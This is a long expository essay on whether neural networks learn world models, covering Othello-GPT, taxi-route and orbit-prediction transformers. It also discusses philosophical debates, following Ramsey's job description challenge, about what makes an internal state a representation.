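Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that networks trained on text, images, sound and brain recordings share a good deal of structure, but reject the Platonic conclusion. The shared structure might come from the methods that turn data into vectors, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. The second possibility applies to images as well as text, because people choose what to photograph just as they choose what to write. Images and text therefore aren't independent records of the world. Similarly, the CIELAB colour space measures how different two colours look to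 people, rather than a physical property of light alone, so a model that matches it might be tracking human vision.

Agreement between systems is still useful evidence, because it makes a structure less likely to be an accident of one training run and gives researchers a reason to look for a common source. To find out what the structure represents, though, they have to look at what each system does with it. Suppose a paint-mixing machine and a text predictor have identical layouts of colours, and English speakers start using "violet" for a shade of green. The machine can keep mixing the same paints with the same layout, but the text predictor will start making mistakes until somebody retrains it.

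## Testing whether a network contains a world model

Researchers often say that a network has a world model when its states mirror a whole game board or street map. But people use the term in so many ways that it can be unclear what they disagree about, even in the heated arguments that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) report in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They propose a definition that researchers can test.

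It starts with a world *W*, such as a living room, and an observation function α that turns the world into the network's input *X*, such as a camera image. The network computes a function *f* from *X* to an output *Y*, such as motor commands for a robot vacuum cleaner. If we cut the network at some layer, *f* divides into *f*₁, which turns the input into the state *Z* at that layer, and *f*₂, which turns *Z* into the output. The state contains a world model *M* if there are two simple functions, φ from *W* to *M* and *g* from *Z* to *M*, such that for every state *w* of the world

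φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))).

Here φ might reduce the living room to the robot's position on a floor plan, and *g* might be a linear probe that reads a position from the activations. The equation then requires the probe's reading to match the robot's real position, though in practice a good approximation is enough.

If the functions didn't have to be simple, every network would pass the test, because we could pick any *g* and define *M* as whatever it returned. For φ, "simple" often just means a person can understand it. This is vague, but hard to avoid when the world is a real living room.

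This definition is weaker than what many people mean by a world model, because it requires the network to represent the current state of the world but not to predict how an action would change it. The definition also concerns what is inside the network rather than how well it performs. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a look-up table, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no point in saying that the program has a model of the game.

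### Learned, emergent and causal

Even with simple functions, the definition includes some trivial cases. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore add three conditions.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read *M* straight from the input. Suppose the input is a series of angles of a swinging pendulum, and a linear probe can read the pendulum's speed from the network's state. Speed is roughly the difference between two successive angles divided by the time between them, which is a linear function of the input, so the network may have computed little itself. A theorem by Floris Takens shows that this problem is quite general. If *n* numbers describe a system's state, then under mild conditions 2*n* + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct it. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed, so five angles are enough. Where the input and the state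 differ greatly in size, researchers can compare the trained network with a random one instead.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can read *M* from the output. A network trained to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable has to have information about sentiment somewhere, because that is what it outputs. ("Emergent" often means that an ability appears suddenly during training, but not here.)

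Nothing so far connects *M* with what the network does. One half of a layer could contain a perfect floor plan while later layers used only the other half. In the strongest case, *M* is *causally complete*, which means that *f*₂(*z*) = φ₂(*g*(*z*)) for some function φ₂, so nothing else in the state affects the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that anyone will find such a model inside ChatGPT. For a model to be *causal*, it only has to determine some aspect of the output. If *s* is a function that picks out this aspect, the condition is

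*s*(*f*₂(*z*)) = φ₂(*g*(*z*)).

The sentiment neuron roughly meets this condition, because its value determines the sentiment of the text the network writes, though not the next character. The chosen aspect of the output has to vary, since anything could "determine" an aspect that never changes.

### Othello-GPT

The best-studied example comes from Othello, a two-player game on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of moves, with no description of the rules or the board, and had to predict the next move.

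In new games, Othello-GPT's most probable move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A version trained on only about 140,000 championship games chose an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time. To rule out simple memorisation, the researchers removed every game with a particular opening move, one of four possible, from another version's training data. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

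Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe did badly, but a non-linear one did well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a linear probe also works if its labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. The last row of the table gives their result, and the other rows give results from Li and colleagues.

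| Probe and its labels | Network | Lowest error in any layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "empty" | none | 47 |
| Linear, black/white/empty | Untrained | 26.7 |
| Linear, black/white/empty | Trained | 20.4 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | Untrained | 25.4 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | Trained | 1.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | Trained | 0.4 |

The change of labels matters because black discs are "mine" before black's moves and "yours" before white's. Whether a disc is black depends on both whose it is and whose turn it is, and neither fact helps without the other. A weighted sum can't detect this pattern, just as it can't detect whether exactly one of two units is on. The first linear probe failed because it was trained to find disc color, which the network doesn't encode directly.

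To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the non-linear probe decoded a different colour for one disc. They then took the network's *N* most probable moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Judged by the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors per case without the change and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised moves for those positions, so this is strong evidence that it computes moves from the board. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

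Othello-GPT meets the three conditions fairly well. Which squares are occupied is trivial to work out, since they are the four central squares, which start full, and those in the list of moves. But the owner of each disc depends on all the captures so far, and no simple function of the moves gives that. The board isn't contained in the output either, because different boards can have the same legal moves. The interventions show that the network's internal board affects its predicted moves, though it doesn't seem to determine them alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the right board, and this became more common as the game went on. A shortcut could work late in the game, when most empty squares may be legal moves anyway. Changing the internal board at that stage still changed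 the predicted moves as expected, so the network seems to combine the board with shortcuts.

The finding holds for more than one architecture. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*).

### Many local rules

The network's method for working out the board is less tidy than the rules of the game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extends the work of earlier researchers, who found a neuron with a rule for four squares in a line. If someone has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". The rule covers only those four squares, whereas a person would learn one rule for captures anywhere on the board. It also doesn't check who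 owns B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other neurons then have to correct it.

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes/no questions about the board whose answers predict how active the neuron will be. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep explained over 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The trees also captured most of what these neurons do. Othello-GPT still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced the neurons with their trees, whereas removing the neurons sharply reduced its accuracy.

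In a finer test, they switched off the neurons that, according to the trees, detect one pattern that makes a move legal. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions with that pattern, but in only 8 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. (These figures exclude the middle of the board, where the results were worse.) The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe. But in most positions with the pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms must also support it.

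On the definition above, Othello-GPT's representation of the board counts as a world model even if the network computes it using a collection of local rules. Those rules are, however, evidence against the stronger claim that the network has learned the general rules of Othello. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg themselves say that Othello-GPT uses brittle heuristics alongside its model of the board.

In November 2026, Cao, Hindupur and Ba reported a further limit in *From States to Dynamics*. The total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent near the end. This is compatible with the much lower error rate that Li and colleagues reported, because their rate counts only the most probable move. Linear probes could tell legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those to an occupied square, those that capture nothing and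 those made out of turn. Cao and colleagues haven't yet tested whether changing the activations along the directions the probes found would make the network break a particular rule.

Researchers have also read board positions from networks trained on chess moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, which receives the board as its input, so finding the current board inside it would be trivial. They found that the network represents good moves several turns ahead, or at least future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. This is closer to simulating the game than the definition requires.

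### Places and dates

One of the best-known claims about world models in general language models comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who reported that a linear probe can read from a model's activations where a place is and when an event happened. It is less clear that this is a *learned* world model.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of many things, including geography. Such counts have so many dimensions that a linear map from them to almost anything is bound to exist. The result is still interesting because the structure remains in the few dimensions where the counts vary most. They conclude that more work would be needed to show that the places and dates are learned. *World Properties without World Models*, discussed in the last section, has since done some of this work by showing how much of the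 evidence fixed word vectors can reproduce.

The learned condition doesn't fit this case perfectly, though. A language model's input is a particular text, such as "Lisbon is", which doesn't give Lisbon's latitude. The word counts come from the whole body of training text. If the model has extracted coordinates from that text, it has learned something in the ordinary sense, even if a much simpler method could have done the same. I think the comparison with word counts is better understood as a test of whether a language model adds anything to simpler methods. For places and dates, it seems to add something, but less than the phrase "world model" suggests.

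The condition applies more directly to *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and trained probes to read the spatial relation from its activations. The probes were almost perfect, but the word "above" was in the sentence, so a simple function of the input could have done as well. The arrangement of the relations is more informative. If the model has a consistent space, adding its vectors for "above" and "right" should give roughly its vector for "diagonally above and to the right". After the researchers reduced the activations to a few dimensions, such sums were on average 6 degrees from the right direction, but in the full activations they were 67 degrees off. The model's state may well contain a consistent space of a few dimensions, but most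 of the difference between these relations lies outside it.

### A taxi model that took illegal turns

Researchers can test whether a network behaves as if it had a model of the world without looking inside it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that the obvious test, counting legal moves, is too easy. They imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven uses no information about the board, yet more than 99 per cent of its moves are legal, because a column is a legal move until it is full.

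They propose two harder tests, for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them:

- *Compression*: if two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction*: if two sequences lead to different states, the network should allow different continuations. The test looks for the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from the other, which may be many moves long.

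They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on a map with slightly altered distances, and one from random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turn (%) | Probe finds current intersection (%) | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction (precision) | Valid routes with 10% random detours (%) |
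|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 8 |
| Altered shortest | 100 | 92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 3 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 100 |

All three networks almost always chose a legal turn, and the first found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys. But when the researchers replaced one turn in ten with a random legal one, the two networks trained on shortest routes nearly always failed. The one trained on random walks performed well until the researchers replaced three turns in four.

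The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Even the map from the network trained on random walks contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the city's street map.

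In the same study, Othello-GPT did well on both tests when trained on random games but badly when trained on championship games. Random moves probably help because they expose a network to many states that good players and taxi drivers avoid.

### A good map inside the taxi model

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the taxi network trained on random walks and found a good map. They computed a direction for each intersection by subtracting the network's overall average state from its average state there. They could use these directions to identify 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also added an intersection's direction to the activations and then gave the network a turn. For 77 per cent of the streets they tested, the direction that grew most was that of the correct next intersection,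 and for 93 per cent, the correct direction was among the five that grew most.

The network also uses its position on the map. The researchers chose pairs of intersections that were next to the same destination but required different turns to reach it. They then replaced the direction for one intersection with the direction for the other. The network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases, compared with 8 per cent when they used random intersections and none when they changed nothing. They don't claim that the network uses everything they could decode. For example, a linear readout recovered latitude and longitude very accurately, but they haven't shown that the network uses those coordinates.

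Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to superposition rather than a faulty map. The directions for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. This overlap usually doesn't matter because the signal for the taxi's real position is strong enough. When that signal weakens, the direction for another intersection can become more active, and the network picks a turn that would be legal there.

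The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1 per cent of states in routes like the training ones meet both conditions, compared with 5.4 per cent in the test that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map. On such long routes, the network makes an illegal turn in 8.5 per cent of rides. Confusing two intersections is often harmless, because the network represents intersections that have the same legal turns with similar directions. Vafa and colleagues had treated such grouping as a sign of a poor world model, but here it reduces errors in a network whose world model is good.

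The low compression score has a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, including 94 that had failed the compression test. In every pair, the network's state after each route indicated the same, correct intersection, so the errors arose later, on the difficult routes that followed.

Strengthening the signal for the correct position after each move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The compression score is still far from 1, so a weak signal may not explain everything. But the main argument is convincing, because a driver with a perfect map can still take a wrong turn after losing track of where the car is, and we couldn't reconstruct the map from such turns.

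For the two networks trained on shortest routes, the internal and behavioural tests largely agree. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 per cent of intersections in one network and 17 per cent in the other with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The earlier probe identified the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time in the same networks, but it used a different readout and averaged over all positions on the test routes. A high average doesn't show that a network represents every intersection well.

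A network can also behave better without having a better map. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) reran the taxi experiment with narrower networks of 48 layers, after finding that extra depth helped far more than extra width. They also changed the test so that it didn't require planning further ahead than the training routes did. When Beckmann and colleagues examined a network of this shape, it completed 97 per cent of the long rides without an illegal turn, compared with 91.5 per cent for the original. Intersections were no easier to decode from this network, which had a similar map but was better at tracking its position on it.

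### Planets without gravity

The taxi network had a better model than its behaviour suggested. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite case, a network that made excellent predictions without a world model. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could accurately predict where a planet would go next, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. Kepler could also predict orbits, because he knew they are ellipses with the sun at one focus. Newton explained them by a force that also accounts for many other things.

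To test whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, the researchers trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet. If it already represented the quantities in the law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict forces well. Instead, it predicted them badly. The formula that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense, and it changed when the researchers used other solar systems.

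They call this an inductive bias probe, because it tests how a network generalises from little data. For worlds with a finite number of states, they give each state a random label of 0 or 1, train the network on a few examples, and compare its predictions *m*(*x*) for other inputs. They compute

*R* = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | same state) and *D* = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | different states).

A network that always gives the same answer has a perfect *R* of 1 but a *D* of 0, so a network has to score well on both. Othello networks tended to give the same answer for different boards with the same legal moves. This is consistent with the evidence that Othello-GPT uses the board, because a network can encode the whole board and still generalise from a few new examples by another property it also encodes.

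Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suggest that the orbit network failed to learn the law of gravity because gravity depends on distance and the network had no accurate distances to work with. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that token 3,500 was next to token 3,501, and it learned this ordering only roughly. The best linear readout of position from its token vectors had an *R*² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

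Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added to make them more stable. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see. With a long history, they fitted an ellipse to the earlier points and continued it, as Kepler might have done. With only the most recent positions, they developed internal representations of the force. Two positions are enough to predict the next one with Newton's law:

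**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* Δ*t*² **r**(*t*)/|**r**(*t*)|³.

Suppose a planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1, with *GM* = 1 and Δ*t* = 0.2. If it was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), the formula gives its next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Continuing the circle through the earlier points gives the same answer, so we can't tell from accurate predictions which method a network uses.

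A network can fail the test for Newton's law and still have a world model. A network that fits ellipses has a model of orbits, but not one that gives the force on a planet. Both kinds of test are relative to the *M* the researcher chose.

### From toy worlds to general language models

The 2026 results on Othello, taxis and orbits all come from networks trained on a single task, in worlds whose true state researchers can calculate. The largest, the taxi network, has 1.5 billion weights and a design from 2019. These results are the clearest evidence that training on sequences can produce a world model, but we can learn little from them about how good the world models of today's leading language models are.

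Existing behavioural tests on general models are older. Vafa and colleagues gave 2024 models logic puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating, but its compression score was only 0.21, because when two sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. Given the taxi result, we can't conclude that GPT-4 had no consistent representation of the seats, since it might have had one and used it unreliably. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and others, which found that language models can form a representation from their prompt and then fail to use it when a task requires it.

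For general-purpose systems, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect at most *local* world models, which hold for some subset of the states of the world. A language model might track the board in an Othello game when someone types in the moves, but have no world model for the seating puzzle. Even within one game, the world model could depend on how the moves are written, so a researcher who found a representation of the board when the input was "A4, B3" would still have to check for it when a chatty description of the match gave the same moves.

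## Asking whether the state does the job of a representation

Suppose a direction in BERT carries information about part of speech, BERT's later layers use that information, and the training history makes the direction about verbs. The philosopher William Ramsey would still ask why we should call the direction a representation and not just one of the causes of BERT's output. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he calls this the job description challenge. Anyone who says a system contains representations has to explain how some state of the system functions as one.

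Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, gives the example of a physiologist who says that kidneys use representations to filter blood. If we ask how, the physiologist might describe the kidney's filtering units and the hormones that regulate them. This could be a good explanation of how kidneys work, but it would give us no reason to talk about representations.

A theory of content doesn't meet the challenge by itself, because it explains what a state is about, not what makes it a representation. On Millikan's theory, for example, a flow of adrenaline represents situations that require strenuous activity, since its function is to prepare the body for them. Ramsey doesn't see why preparing the body for action is any more like representing than filtering blood is.

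He doesn't define "representation", but he treats three features of the ordinary notion as central. Representations are about something, they can misrepresent it, and their content matters to what they cause. A paper map has all three, but only because people read it. Nobody reads the states inside a brain or a network, so a theory has to explain in mechanical terms how those states could have these features.

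As Facchin explains in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, philosophers usually try to determine by analogy whether a state does the job of a representation. If a state works the way a map does, it functions as a representation. An analogy can also count against calling a state a representation. If part of a device works like a battery, we learn nothing more by saying that it represents how much longer the device can run.

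### A gun's firing pin

When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin strikes the cartridge. The pin's position therefore carries information about the trigger:

P(trigger pulled | pin touching cartridge) > P(trigger pulled).

The position of a gun's firing pin depends on the position of the trigger. Gunmakers include the pin because of this dependence, and moving the pin fires the gun. So the pin carries information about the trigger, affects the output and has the right kind of history. Yet hardly anyone would say that a gun represents the position of its own trigger, since the pin only passes on a push.

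Ramsey thinks that many detectors in brains and networks are no different from a gun's firing pin. Akagi writes in *Representation Re-construed* that Ramsey's target is the "receptor notion", on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Ramsey claims that scientists rely on this notion when they describe cells in the visual cortex as representing edges, or cells in a frog's brain as representing flies. But the same notion makes the firing pin a representation of the trigger. In another of Ramsey's examples, which Akagi cites, rusting iron would represent the presence of water and oxygen.

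Dretske's theory excludes the rust, because it requires something to have recruited the state for its dependence on the target, but it doesn't exclude the pin. Ramsey makes the same point with a tree that someone plants to shade a particular spot in the afternoon. The gardener exploits the way the shadow depends on the sun's position, but only to keep cool. Someone else could use the same tree's shadow to tell the time. Both people rely on the same dependence, but only the second uses it as information about the sun.

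### Ramsey's four notions of representation

The blog post *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation* describes the book as distinguishing four notions of representation. One is the receptor notion, which Ramsey rejects.

Ramsey also rejects *tacit* representation, the common idea that a network's knowledge is spread throughout its connections. To him, this only means that the connections dispose the network to settle into certain patterns of activity. Many physical structures produce dispositions without representing anything. The structure of glass, for instance, disposes it to shatter but doesn't represent shattering.

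Morgan thinks this argument depends on a misleading picture of explicit representations as something like words on a page. An ordinary computer may scatter the parts of a symbol across its memory, and they make up that symbol only because of how the processor reads them, which is also a disposition. This seems a good reply to anyone who thinks a network's weights are too spread out to represent, but it isn't yet a reason to think that they do.

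Ramsey accepts *input-output* representation, which he associates with explanations that break a task into simpler ones. Suppose a calculator multiplies 4 by 3 by adding 4 three times. To explain why its circuits multiply, rather than just describe them, we have to take the states that enter and leave its adding mechanism as standing for numbers. Likewise, in the explanation of how Llama-3.1-8B calculates months, we take one of the model's states as standing for a running total.

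Morgan doubts Ramsey's general argument because we break a task down to reach parts too simple to deal with the task's subject matter. In the Llama case, though, the adding step can deal with numbers without dealing with months. Facchin mentions the philosopher Frances Egan's version of the notion, in which such states stand for the mathematical objects a system computes with.

The fourth notion, which Ramsey also accepts, is *structural* representation. His example is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, steering the car round an S-shaped bend. The groove stands in for the road without anyone having to interpret it, and the match between their shapes explains why the car stays on the road.

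Ramsey associates the two notions he accepts with older theories, which explained thinking as operations on symbols. He thinks connectionist theories, which use neural networks, mostly rely on the two he rejects. According to Sprevak's review of the book, Ramsey expects that scientists could call these states relays or dispositions instead of representations and carry on much as before. Morgan replies that connectionists had long understood trained networks as having the structure of the things they classify. The street map inside the taxi network is a stronger example of such structure than any Morgan had.

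Ramsey had already questioned representations in connectionist networks in a 1997 paper. He considered both the hidden units and the connection weights, and argued that the usual reasons for calling them representations gave the word no explanatory use, so researchers would lose nothing by dropping it.

In 2017, he complained that any causally relevant state had come to count as a representation. He suspected that the word had spread partly because researchers thought a theory had to include representations to count as a theory of cognition. He wasn't arguing that there are no representations. He thought that people who believe in them should be the most worried, because if the word covers every step in the processing, it can't be used to explain what is special about some steps.

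### When a direction is more than a relay

Suppose a direction in a language model becomes active when a user writes in French, and makes the model answer in French. A probe can use the direction to identify French messages almost perfectly. Erasing the direction makes the model answer French messages in English, and adding it to an English message makes the model answer in French. All of this could also be true of a relay, since measuring and moving a gun's firing pin would give much the same kind of results.

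Changing the task would be more informative. If the user asks which language the message is in and wants the answer in English, the direction should help the model produce the word "French". If the user wants a German translation, the direction should help the model process the message as French while writing in German. A researcher could write down what the model should do in each task if it treats the message as French, then add the direction to English messages and compare the results. If the model starts writing in French every time, the direction probably just controls the output language.

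A representation has to have the effects we would expect from its content together with the contents of other states. Having several effects isn't enough, since a car's crankshaft turns the wheels and drives the generator without representing anything. Othello-GPT does well by this standard, because the effect of changing one disc in its internal board depends on the surrounding discs, as it should under the rules. The neurons with rules for only a few squares look much more like relays. A network could therefore use many relays to build something that stands in for a board.

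Another sign would be that the direction is active and affects the model's output when the model isn't reading any French. For example, this might happen when a story mentions that a character from Lyon is about to speak, before any French appears. This wouldn't be conclusive, because the word "Lyon" could have set off the relay. It would be better evidence if the direction depended on the whole situation and stayed inactive when the story had already said that the character speaks only English.

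Philosophers call a state directive if its role is to bring something about rather than to describe how things are. Ward (2026) argues that attributing content to a directive state helps to explain something when the state can contribute to the same outcome through different sorts of behaviour. On this view, a directive state that is inseparable from one particular behaviour isn't a representation. The sentiment neuron might meet Ward's condition, since holding it at a positive value led the network to write favourable reviews in many different words, but it is less clear whether writing different sentences counts as different sorts of behaviour.

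### Whether detectors and maps differ in kind

Philosophers still disagree about whether detectors are representations. Artiga (2026) describes a division between liberal views, on which detectors can be representations, and stricter views, on which only more sophisticated mechanisms qualify.

Morgan's first objection to Ramsey's argument is that it doesn't rule out detectors as representations. Fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and help them avoid extreme heat. Like the gardener, the fly exploits a dependence to keep cool, but the neurons may also inform it about where the heat is. In the same way, someone can read a weather report to decide whether to carry an umbrella and still learn from it that rain is likely. So Ramsey has shown at most that being a detector isn't enough to make something a representation.

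Morgan's other objection is that detectors and structural representations are the same thing. In a thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room gets warmer. The order of its possible shapes matches the order of the possible temperatures, which is a structural correspondence. Even a low-oil warning light has two states that match two conditions of the engine. It has fewer states than a fuel gauge, but Morgan thinks it is just as much a measuring device.

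Morgan then compares two theories. The psychologist Randy Gallistel's structural theory requires a correspondence that depends on causal relations with the target and guides behaviour towards it. Dretske's theory requires a state that the system recruits to guide behaviour towards the target because the state responds to the target. Any reliable response comes with some correspondence, so whatever satisfies one theory also satisfies the other. The internal clocks that keep plants in step with day and night satisfy both. Morgan concludes that these theories may describe real representations, but not distinctively mental ones, and that we need a richer theory to explain memory and imagination.

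Morgan also mentions a 1988 neural network that Lehky and Sejnowski trained to work out the shapes of objects from shading. By examining how the rest of the network used some of its units, they found that those units helped calculate how curved a surface was. The same units responded to edges and lines, much like cells in the visual cortex, so they looked like detectors for those features. The inputs that activate a unit can therefore be a poor guide to its job.

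Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, reply that a thermostat has a correspondence but doesn't use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its strip bends by 17, 33 and 34 units at 17, 33 and 34 degrees. We then alter the strip so that it bends by only 18 units at 33 degrees, which makes that state closer to the one for 17 degrees than to the one for 34. The thermostat still works as well as before, as long as the furnace turns on at 17 units and off at 18 and 34. Each state has to occur at the right temperature and have the right effect, but its relation to the other states makes no difference.

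A map differs from a thermostat because someone planning a route uses the positions of places on the map to work out which ones lie between the start and the destination. If we move one place to the wrong part of the map, many of these routes will be wrong. By this standard, the circle of weekdays in Llama may be more like the thermostat. If the later layers only respond to which of seven regions the state is in, the order of the days around the circle presumably doesn't matter.

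Gładziejewski and Miłkowski claim that the similarity between an internal map and its target itself causes success. To defend this, they separate what an animal does from whether it succeeds. Changing the map in a rat's brain changes where the rat goes, but we can't tell from the altered map alone whether the rat will find food. If someone rearranges the maze to fit the altered map, the rat can succeed again. A useful experiment would therefore vary the internal state and the target separately, and check whether success depends on the match between them.

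They add that the environment controls what a system does when it relies on detectors. One person might cross a city by reacting to landmarks in ways she has learned, turning left at a church and right at a later crossing. Another might follow a satellite navigation system, whose internal map determines the instructions. A system that uses a structural representation is more like the second person, and can even use the representation to plan a journey that nobody has made. The chess network that represents moves several turns ahead is a plausible example, since it can't be reacting to moves that haven't been played yet.

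### Facchin's smoke detector

Facchin agrees with Morgan that detectors and structural representations are alike, but concludes that neither meets Ramsey's challenge. He argues that a thermostat's working depends on a correspondence between its strip and the temperature. Even if the order of the strip's shapes doesn't matter, the order in which they occur does. If the room goes from 17 to 33 degrees while the strip goes through the corresponding states in the wrong order, the furnace will turn on and off at the wrong times. Facchin concludes that every working detector exploits at least this correspondence in temporal order.

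This seems a weak reply to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski. If the strip is in the right state at every moment, its states are automatically in the right order. The thermostat has no mechanism that compares earlier states with later ones, so the match in timing explains nothing beyond what the individual responses explain.

Facchin has a better argument against relying on the link between accuracy and success. The less closely a firing pin's position matches the trigger's, the less reliable the gun is. So the match matters to the gun's success, but the pin still doesn't seem to be a representation. There is also evidence that people can benefit from beliefs that are a little too optimistic. These are surely representations, even though their inaccuracy makes them useful.

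Facchin considers an earlier account by Gładziejewski the most demanding. It requires a state to be structurally similar to its target, to guide action through that similarity, and to be able to work without causal contact with the target. The system must also be able to detect the state's errors. Facchin argues that a robot made only of simple detectors meets all four conditions. The robot learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze, and its movements depended on the mismatch between the signals it received and those it "expected".

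He then imagines a smoke detector in a place where fires also produce heavy, toxic fumes. The fumes stay near the floor after the fire is out, so the detector on the ceiling can't sense them. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores energy while the alarm rings and keeps it ringing afterwards. A longer fire produces more fumes and also leaves more energy in the capacitor, so the stored energy roughly matches the amount of fumes. To deal with false alarms, the engineer adds a timer that switches the alarm off unless a second sensor detects heat.

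Facchin argues that the capacitor now meets all four conditions, although it is only a battery that keeps an alarm ringing. If he is right, even this account doesn't distinguish representations from ordinary causes. He doesn't think this makes Ramsey's challenge impossible to meet, since his argument doesn't apply to input-output representations.

It is less obvious whether the capacitor is a representation than whether the firing pin is. The engineer chose the capacitor so that the alarm would follow the level of fumes, which the device can't sense, and the alarm is wrong when it doesn't match that level. A ship's navigator does something similar when estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, out of sight of land. Someone could reasonably accept that the capacitor is a very simple representation. Knowing that it stores energy doesn't settle the question, since a paper map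 is a representation even though we can also describe it as ink on a sheet.

### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman tries to meet Ramsey's worry directly, with conditions strict enough to keep the word "representation" useful. On his account, an internal state represents a feature if it meets all four:

- *Information*: the state carries information about the feature.
- *Exploitability*: the system can exploit that information.
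- *Behaviour*: exploiting the information enables the system's robust behaviour in relation to the feature.
- *Role*: the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but that information wouldn't be exploitable if the owner could use the map only to mop up spilled milk. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the conditions don't disrupt it. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder in many different circumstances. We need a different explanation for each route if we describe only the activity in the squirrel's nervous system, but a single explanation covers them all if we say that the squirrel represents the feeder's location.

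Without the condition on role, a state would represent everything it carries information about. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. But the owner doesn't use that information, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

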